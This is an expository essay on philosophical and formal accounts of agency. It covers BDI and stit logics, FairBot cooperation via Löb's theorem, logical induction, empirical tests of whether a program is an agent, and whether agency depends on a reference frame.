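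An AgentSpeak program's beliefs are stored facts and its intentions are partly executed plans, rather than sets of possible worlds. It also need not obey the commitment rules, since it can drop a whole intention when one plan fails. A single-minded agent would keep the intention as long as it believed it could achieve the goal another way, so the programmer has to supply a backup plan to get the same behaviour.

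Some recent LLM-driven agents use the BDI framework directly. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which combines language models with Jason, a platform for an extended version of AgentSpeak. It also describes NatBDI, whose beliefs and plan conditions are sentences in ordinary language. A language model judges whether the beliefs entail a plan's condition. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies the framework more loosely, treating an agent's written plans and queued tool calls as its intentions. It recommends letting the language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules in the surrounding program determine which plans the agent adopts and when it reconsiders them. But BDI is not the standard design for LLM-driven agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents BDI agents as a separate tradition, rooted in cognitive science and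 logic, from the assistants that increasingly run on language models.

A to-do list in an agent's prompt is a set of intentions in Cohen and Levesque's sense only if the agent keeps each task until it believes the task is done or impossible. If the surrounding program shortens a long transcript and cuts out an unfinished task, the agent abandons that task without believing it done or impossible. An engineer can test for this by running the agent until the transcript is shortened and checking whether it still pursues the task. It is harder to say whether the text in the prompt amounts to belief, unless we treat beliefs as a useful way of describing behaviour.

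### Seeing to it that

The philosophers Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed stit, short for "sees to it that", a logic of agency that does not use beliefs, goals or intentions. Stit again represents time as a tree, whose points are moments. A history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's action can rule out some futures but usually cannot pick out a single one. The theory therefore divides the histories through each moment into groups, called choice cells, one for each action open to the agent.

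Suppose a program at a junction can send a marker left or right while a second program opens or shuts a door in the left corridor. The right corridor is longer but always leads to the goal.

| History | First program's choice | Second program's choice | Does the marker reach the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Open | Yes |
| 2 | Left | Shut | No |
| 3 | Right | Open | Yes |
| 4 | Right | Shut | Yes |

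On the "deliberative" version of stit, an agent sees to it that φ if two conditions hold:

1. φ is true in every history in the choice cell that the agent's action selects.
2. φ is false in at least one history that passes through the same moment.

If the first program goes right, it sees to it that the marker reaches the goal, because the marker gets there in histories 3 and 4 but not in history 2. If it goes left and the door is open, the marker also reaches the goal, but the program has not seen to it, because going left did not guarantee that outcome. An older version, named after Brian Chellas, drops the second condition, which implies that the program also sees to it that two plus two is four.

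*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) states two further assumptions of the theory. First, agents choose independently, so every combination of their available actions must occur in some history, as in the table. Second, an agent cannot choose between two histories before they divide, so if two histories are still identical after a step, every agent must have acted the same way in both during that step.

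### A program with only one option

The grid-world planner follows fixed code, so its present state and input leave it only one possible move. It therefore has only one choice cell, which contains every history through the moment. Deliberative stit would require φ to be true in all these histories and false in at least one of them, which is impossible, so the planner never sees to anything, even if its surroundings are unpredictable. On Chellas's version, it sees to everything that is already inevitable, including things it has no influence over.

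A random number generator would give the planner more choice cells. But if the generator only decided between equally short routes, the planner would have a choice only when the choice made no difference to its goal. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) raises a similar problem for human beings. Random events in the brain could make the future open, but they would not give the person control over which future came about.

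The philosopher Helen Steward holds that agency itself, not just free will, requires an open future. List discusses the compatibilist reply that an agent only has to endorse its action and need not have been able to act otherwise. He thinks this weakens the idea of agency too much, since acting seems to involve settling something that was previously open.

Another reply is that the branches can represent what the rules of a situation permit, whatever the program's code will make it do. A chess program has 20 legal opening moves even if its code always selects the same one. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) discusses stit models in which each agent has several choices, but the actions of all the agents together determine a single outcome. Stit can therefore be applied to deterministic games. This reading lets us say that the first program guaranteed success by going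 right. But the choices then depend only on the situation, so a program that always goes right has the same choices as one that compares the routes, a limitation that empowerment shares.

List's own reply, in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), is that what is possible for an agent depends on its state as described in terms of beliefs and goals, not on every bit in the machine. Suppose the planner wants to reach a corner and believes that two routes are equally short. The order in which its memory stores the routes determines which one it takes. Only one route is possible given the full contents of memory, but both are possible given only the planner's goal and beliefs. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the level of bits and still have real alternatives at the level of beliefs and goals, which is the level that explains its actions.

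Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, objects that this approach does not address the traditional problem and that determinism remains a worry. Someone might agree because leaving the storage order out of the description does not enable the planner to take the other route from its actual state.

List's reply also needs more than the distinction between levels when one route is shorter, because the planner's goal and beliefs then determine its move too. List discusses a similar human case, in which Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List takes this to mean that Luther had another option but could not take it without abandoning his values. We could likewise say that the planner has the option of the longer route but would have to give up its goal to take it. List counts such options as real because explanations in terms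 of beliefs and goals presuppose them. Whether the planner has alternatives then depends on whether it is best explained as an agent, so having alternatives can't be an independent test of agency.

### Programs that reason about each other

When agents are programs that can read each other's source code, the question of what an agent will choose becomes a question of what can be proved about its code. A program that cooperates only with identical code does well against its own copies. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the two defect against each other. Simulating the opponent is no better, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

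Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof about its opponent:

FairBot cooperates with X if Peano arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs because we can encode programs and proofs as numbers. If everything that PA proves is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. But when FairBot plays against another FairBot, each one's move depends on what is provable about the other's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent.

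A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Write □φ for "PA proves φ".

**Löb's theorem:** if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only for statements φ that it already proves. This may be surprising, since □φ → φ only means that φ is true if PA can prove it.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". If PA proves L, then it proves □L → φ. It also proves □L, because the proof of L can be checked in PA, so it proves φ. This argument can be formalized in PA, which gives □L → □φ. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □L → φ, which is equivalent to L. PA therefore proves L, so it also proves □L, and φ follows.

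Take two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. From the programs' definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves each of them separately, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Combining these lines gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
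4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. They cannot both defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. If FairBot instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other defects, the same argument would lead two such programs to defect.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) shows that neither player can gain by replacing its FairBot with another program. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, a replacement that defects gets 1 instead of 2, because the other player's FairBot defects too.

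### What the FairBots lack

This argument does not require an agent to have a body or an energy supply. In the proofs of Barasz and colleagues, the players are formulas of arithmetic rather than running programs, and "cooperates" means that a certain statement about numbers is true. Barasz and colleagues also prove that FairBot treats two programs alike whenever PA can prove that they always behave alike, so its choice does not depend on the exact wording of its opponent's code.

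The case shows that one program's move can depend on reasoning about another's without any physical theory of agency. It does not show that FairBot is an agent in a demanding sense. Barasz and colleagues call any suitable formula an agent, including DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

They do, however, design a program, PrudentBot, that treats some opponents as more responsive than others. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot even though CooperateBot would cooperate whatever FairBot did. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and itself but defects against CooperateBot. The second proof needs the extra axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates.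 Proving this about FairBot requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with the example of a cold virus. A virus that could make its host much sicker but doesn't is formally a CooperateBot, yet people don't repay it by infecting their friends. They acknowledge that their setting is artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require impossibly long computations.

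### Knowing everything that follows

The computations are long because FairBot may search through every proof. BDI logic makes an even stronger assumption about the agent. A logical truth holds in every possible world, including all of the agent's belief worlds, so Rao and Georgeff's agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its other beliefs. Logicians call this logical omniscience. Goals and intentions have the same structure, so the delivery program would also intend every logical truth. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem with belief and note that a weaker semantics could partly relieve it. Stit avoids it by not attributing beliefs to agents.

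*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains that probability theory has the same difficulty. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner must be as certain of the digit as of the sum. A program that has not yet calculated the digit cannot meet this standard.

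We can limit the search instead. Barasz and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length, and two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But a program that writes proofs in binary and tries every string of up to 1,000 bits has about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates to check. A limited search also gives no guidance about statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

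### Prices for unproved statements

Garrabrant and colleagues fill this gap with an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell a share. A slow process proves theorems over time, which settles some of the bets. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the number of steps it takes to compute its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

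Suppose a long-running program always outputs even numbers, and the market prices the claim "output n is even" at 50 cents for every n. A trader could buy one share, wait for a proof to settle the claim, then buy a share in a later one, and stop if it ever lost. It would risk only 50 cents, but its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise its prices for later claims towards a dollar, often long before anyone has calculated those outputs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) argues more generally that if prices failed to reflect a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader would use it to exploit the market.

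When a logical inductor can find no pattern, its prices settle at the observed frequency. For example, if no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, its probability that a given distant digit is a 7 approaches 10 per cent. Its beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit, so at any finite time it can be uncertain about things that follow from what it already knows.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can do this, but their algorithm needs a very large amount of computation. The limit on computing time applies to each trader, but not to the reasoner, which has to withstand all of them. On day n, the algorithm runs the first n traders on a list, combines their trades, and searches by brute force for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. To limit each trader's losses, it also has to check the ways unsettled statements could turn out. A hundred such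 statements can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations of truth and falsehood. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical and say there are only poor guarantees of how soon its beliefs become accurate.

Logical induction also does not specify how an agent should act. A planner embedded in its own world could use it to assign probabilities to what its own code will output. But logical induction provides neither goals nor a way to choose which statements are worth reasoning about, so the planner would have to supply both.

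## How can we tell whether a given program is an agent?

Logic-based accounts start with a definition of an agent and work out what follows from it. Someone with an unfamiliar program instead has to work out whether it is an agent, by watching it run, changing its surroundings or reading its code. Daniel Dennett suggests trying to treat it as one. In his intentional stance, we assume that a system has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. In the physical stance, we predict it from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Dennett argues that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

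A falling stone fails this test because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, while Newton's laws do. A chess program passes easily, because "it wants to win" predicts more than most people could work out from its code. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule is about as simple to state as its goal. Several researchers have tried to replace this informal judgement with a calculation or an experiment.

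### Comparing two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent from its behaviour alone. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it usually pursues in the best way. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

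The test case is a triangle that moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the type of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent heads for one of the four balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate. The calculation averages over all the rules and goals. The table gives −ln P(behaviour) for each kind of explanation, so a lower number means a better explanation.

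| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Each difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. The triangle that went straight to a balloon is therefore about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The triangle that moved at random has an 8 per cent probability of being an agent, because neither the agent explanation nor the device explanation works well.

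The method's result depends on which agents the observer considers. The triangle that switched goals counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that do so. Without this option, the agent explanation scores 92.1 and the device explanation is favoured by about a trillion to one. A triangle that went straight to an unmarked square would also be hard to recognise as an agent, because no goal on the list matches that behaviour.

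Allowing every possible program as a device causes a different problem. One such program consists of a planner and a goal, so the device explanation need only be longer than the agent explanation by the length of the planner's code. The evidence for agency cannot grow beyond that fixed length, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to device programs that take a long time to run. But the agent explanation isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They therefore propose also giving agents less weight, by an amount the observer chooses.

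A lookup table that produced the same moves as the grid-world planner would get the same probability of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept such results. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can play at a high level just by reacting to the current position. Saying that it wants to win is much shorter than describing it mechanically, which would take a huge list of numbers.

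### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that behaviour can look purposeful by accident, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It also points out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice is already so simple that describing it by a goal can't shorten the description. It proposes instead that a system is an agent if it would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

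In one example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese is usually on the right but the ice makes it slip three times in four. But if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

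The same procedure works for a thermostat that switches on below 20 degrees:

1. An engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, so that "on" now lowers the temperature, and leaves the thermostat running for a week.
2. The thermostat still switches on below 20 degrees, although this makes a cold room colder. Its rule has not adapted, so the thermostat is not an agent.
3. The experimenter then widens the system to include the thermostat's designers and tells them about the cooler. They build a thermostat that switches on above 20 degrees, so the rule has now changed.
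4. Finally, the experimenter tells the designers that someone will cut the wire from the switch. They no longer have a reason to prefer either rule, so replacing the heater makes no difference to their design.

The last step shows that the designers changed the rule because of what the switch does to the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The program's policy stops adapting when training ends, so the agent is the training process.

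For this test, the experimenter must be able to change every variable and how each one depends on the others, and the system must have a chance to learn about the changes. A record of behaviour is therefore not nearly enough. Such experiments are easy to run in software. They produce a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which belong to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. It can be wrong when those assumptions fail. For example, the method mistakes a person and a robot with a shared goal for a single agent.

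It can also be unclear what counts as a changed policy. Suppose an LLM-driven agent finds that its "save" command now deletes files, and uses another command from then on. The rule that turns a request into an action has changed, but the rule that turns the whole transcript into an action has not, because the model's weights are fixed. The agent acts differently because the transcript now contains the bad result. It therefore passes the test only if its policy is taken to be the first rule.

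### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Someone who has the code can look for beliefs inside the program. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start with a machine whose states and update rule are fully known, and a POMDP that an observer proposes. They then check that each internal state corresponds to a belief about the POMDP's hidden state, that these beliefs change according to Bayes' rule, and that the machine always outputs the best action for its current belief.

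One of their machines has a number m between 0 and 1 as its state. It outputs 1 if m is below 0.1188 and otherwise outputs 2. If m is 0.5 and the machine receives input 1, its update rule changes m to 0.648. The observer interprets m as the probability that the hidden state is 1. According to the proposed POMDP, the machine's action leads to hidden state 1 with probability 0.45. Input 1 then occurs with probability 0.9 in hidden state 1 and 0.4 in hidden state 2. Bayes' rule gives

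(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

which is exactly the machine's new state. The outputs also match the known best policy for this POMDP, so the interpretation is consistent.

The beliefs only have to be consistent, not true. The hidden state need not exist anywhere outside the interpretation, so a machine can count as an agent even if its beliefs about its surroundings are completely wrong. In the free energy principle, by contrast, a system's beliefs come from its actual surroundings. Biehl and Virgo also require exact updating, so even rounding 0.648 to 0.65 would break this interpretation. This requirement excludes most practical programs.

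Despite this strictness, every deterministic program has at least one consistent interpretation. In this interpretation, the hidden state is an exact copy of the program's own state and changes in the same way, with all inputs equally likely. The program is therefore always assigned a certain and correct belief about the hidden state. If the reward is highest when the program does what its code specifies, as in the proof that every policy maximises some utility, every output is the best possible action. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine together with a particular POMDP, so their test can rule out a proposed interpretation. But the existence of some interpretation doesn't distinguish the machine from a program that prints the date.

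### Measuring how goal-directed a program is

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. For a given utility function, they consider a range of policies from completely random to perfectly optimal. Each is the most random policy that achieves a certain expected utility, which makes it similar to the policies in Ortega and Braun's theory. The score is how much better the best-fitting policy predicts the program's choices than random guessing does:

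goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/number of options)]

summed over the program's decisions. Here p_β(action) is the probability that the policy with setting β gives to the action the program actually took.

Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting policy also does so 80 per cent of the time, and on average gives the mouse's choices a log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to happen by chance. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. A program always scores zero for a goal it can't influence.

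MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching this goal fell, since more policies would succeed by accident. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than its actual goal did.

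To calculate the score, a researcher needs access to the environment to find out what other policies would achieve. They also have to choose the target variables. If the program's own actions can be targets, every deterministic program gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful. For an LLM-driven agent that writes code, a more informative target might be whether the finished code passes its tests.

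The four methods give different answers for a working thermostat:

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Result for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of behaviour, a model of the environment, and lists of possible goals and rules | A probability | Near the borderline, if both descriptions are equally simple |
| Kenton and colleagues | Experiments that change the effects of actions | A diagram of decisions and goals | An agent only together with its designers |
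| Biehl and Virgo | The machine's full dynamics and a proposed POMDP | Yes or no for that POMDP | Yes for at least one POMDP |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Behaviour, access to the environment, and target variables | A score in nats | The maximum for room temperature, if each setting it chooses is the only best one |

### Unexpected abilities in sorting programs

All four methods require someone to suspect first that a particular program is an agent. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, argue that we may be overlooking minimal forms of agency in code we think we understand. They studied bubble, insertion and selection sort, three standard ways of sorting a list of numbers. Normally one central procedure moves the numbers, but in their version each number is a "cell" that follows its own rule, such as swapping places with its left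 neighbour if the neighbour is larger.

Some cells were "frozen", meaning they ignored the instruction to move. The lists of independent cells ended up with fewer errors than the lists sorted by the standard programs. With bubble sort, if other cells could still push the frozen ones aside, one frozen cell caused no errors and three caused 2.6 on average. If nothing could move the frozen cells, one caused 1.9 errors on average and three caused 5.4.

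Zhang and colleagues also report "delayed gratification", in which a list becomes less sorted before it improves. In bubble sort, the improvement after a setback exceeded the setback by 24 per cent on average with no frozen cells, and by 37 per cent with three. They take this as a sign that the cells work around obstacles, although the algorithm contains no instruction to do so.

However, the setbacks depend on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues count the cells that are larger than their left neighbour. In the list 3, 4, 1, 2, these are the 4 and the 2. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, which gives 3, 1, 4, 2. Now only the 4 is larger than its left neighbour, so the list seems to have got worse. But if we count all pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours, the number falls from four to three. Every swap of two neighbours in the wrong order reduces this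 count by exactly one. By this measure, bubble and insertion sort never move away from their goal, with or without frozen cells.

The most surprising result came from lists in which cells followed different rules. Cells with the same rule tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of cells next to a cell of the same type. This share peaked at 0.72 for bubble and selection cells, compared with 0.65 when the two types differed only in label. The figures were 0.69 and 0.57 for insertion and selection, and 0.65 and 0.61 for bubble and insertion.

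*Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a pseudonymous forum post by vladiim, objects that turning each number into an independent actor creates a new system, so the experiments don't study the original algorithm. It adds that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection is fair when applied to claims about the standard programs. But the fact that the cells' behavior follows from the code doesn't by itself show that they lack agency, because everything a deterministic planner does also follows from its code and inputs.

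A better objection is that a simpler explanation, differences in speed, predicts the clustering. Selection cells need about 1,100 swaps to sort a list of 100, while bubble and insertion cells need about 2,450 and 2,480, so the selection cells reach their places first and end up together. Zhang and colleagues tested this with lists that contained repeated numbers, so that clusters could survive to the end. Clusters survived in both mixtures that included selection cells, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, whose speeds are similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in efficiency can explain the clustering, in which case attributing to the cells a preference for their own kind is unnecessary.

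### Four choices behind every answer

Whether bubble sort ever moves away from its goal depends on how the observer measures progress. Abel and colleagues find that each of their four conditions for agency likewise depends on a reference frame.

Niels Bohr, the physicist, gave an example that illustrates the difficulty of drawing a boundary between an agent and its environment. A person who uses a stick to feel their way is perceiving with it, so we might count the stick as part of them, but we might also count it as an object they are holding. A learning program that contains a neural network has the same ambiguity. We could draw the boundary around the whole network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of the environment. These choices can lead to different optimal policies.

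Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in our model. If we leave out the wrecking ball that knocks over a wall, we could describe falling over as something the wall does. Once the model includes the ball and its operator, the source seems to be elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method also depends on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out a system's real goal, the method labels the variables that lead directly to that goal as goals. In the thermostat example, room temperature might stop counting as a goal once the model included the comfort of the people in the room.

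We need a standard for attributing goals that rules out silly ones. Without one, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Possible standards include simplicity and predictive usefulness, but facts about the rock don't determine which one we should use. Whether a system counts as adjusting its behavior depends, as with the thermostat, on whether a new output is enough or the rule that produces the output has to change.

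### Relative, like velocity?

Even if agency depends on a frame, it does not follow that an observer can call anything an agent. Velocity also depends on a frame, but it is not arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 metres per second is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. An observer can choose either frame, but each frame has only one correct answer.

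Agency, like velocity, depends on the frame of reference. Once someone has specified the mouse's options, the target and the utility function, the score of 0.19 follows. Two researchers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may both be right if one counts its designers as part of the system and the other doesn't.

The comparison with velocity is weaker when we convert between frames. To convert a velocity, we only have to add the speed of the train. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency, and they leave a precise definition of reference frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work. Some partial rules exist. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a program's decisions are related to a later result only through some intermediate state, the program must be at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the result. A program that aims at a result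 next week will therefore also seem to aim at the state tomorrow that leads to it. But no similar rule converts the score for one boundary into the score for any other.

Frames for agency also differ from those for velocity because some are better than others, whereas the ground is no more correct a frame than the train. When Orseau and colleagues allowed their agents to switch goals, the score for the same path fell from 92.1 to 30.3, a large improvement in prediction. We can therefore use predictive success to rule out many frames, including those in which the rock wants to convince people of something. Abel and colleagues mention predictive success as one possible principle for choosing frames, though they say it is unclear which principles we can defend.

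On Dennett's criterion, whether it is useful to treat a program as an agent depends on the observer's abilities. A person with limited time gains a lot from treating a Go program as if it wants to win. Someone with unlimited computing power would gain nothing, because they could predict its moves by running the code. Frame-dependence doesn't make agency arbitrary, but it means that "this program is an agent" is incomplete until we specify the boundary, the variables, the standards and sometimes the observer.

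### Do organisms escape the problem?

Abel and colleagues do not restrict their argument to software, and their example of the stick concerns a person. Kenton's test applies to organisms much as it does to thermostats. Suppose an insect reflexively flies towards light, and light now leads it into danger. If the individual insect cannot learn, its reflex stays the same and it fails the test. Natural selection may change the reflex over many generations, so the insect together with its evolutionary history could pass. Humans pass more easily because one can usually just tell them that their actions will have a different effect.

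Autonomy theorists would reply that self-production gives an organism a boundary and a goal that do not depend on an observer, whereas someone has to decide which parts of a neural network belong to the agent. This difference is real and gives biologists a good reason to choose one boundary over others. But it supports a claim about agency only if we have already decided that agency depends on self-production. Someone studying how a blind person finds their way may still get better predictions by counting the person's stick as part of the agent.

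An experimenter can restart a program from exactly the same state, change a single variable and compare the runs, which is rarely possible with an animal. The code also often specifies the program's inputs and available actions. It may therefore be easier to state a frame precisely for a program and test what follows from it, even when nothing about the program makes that frame the obvious one.
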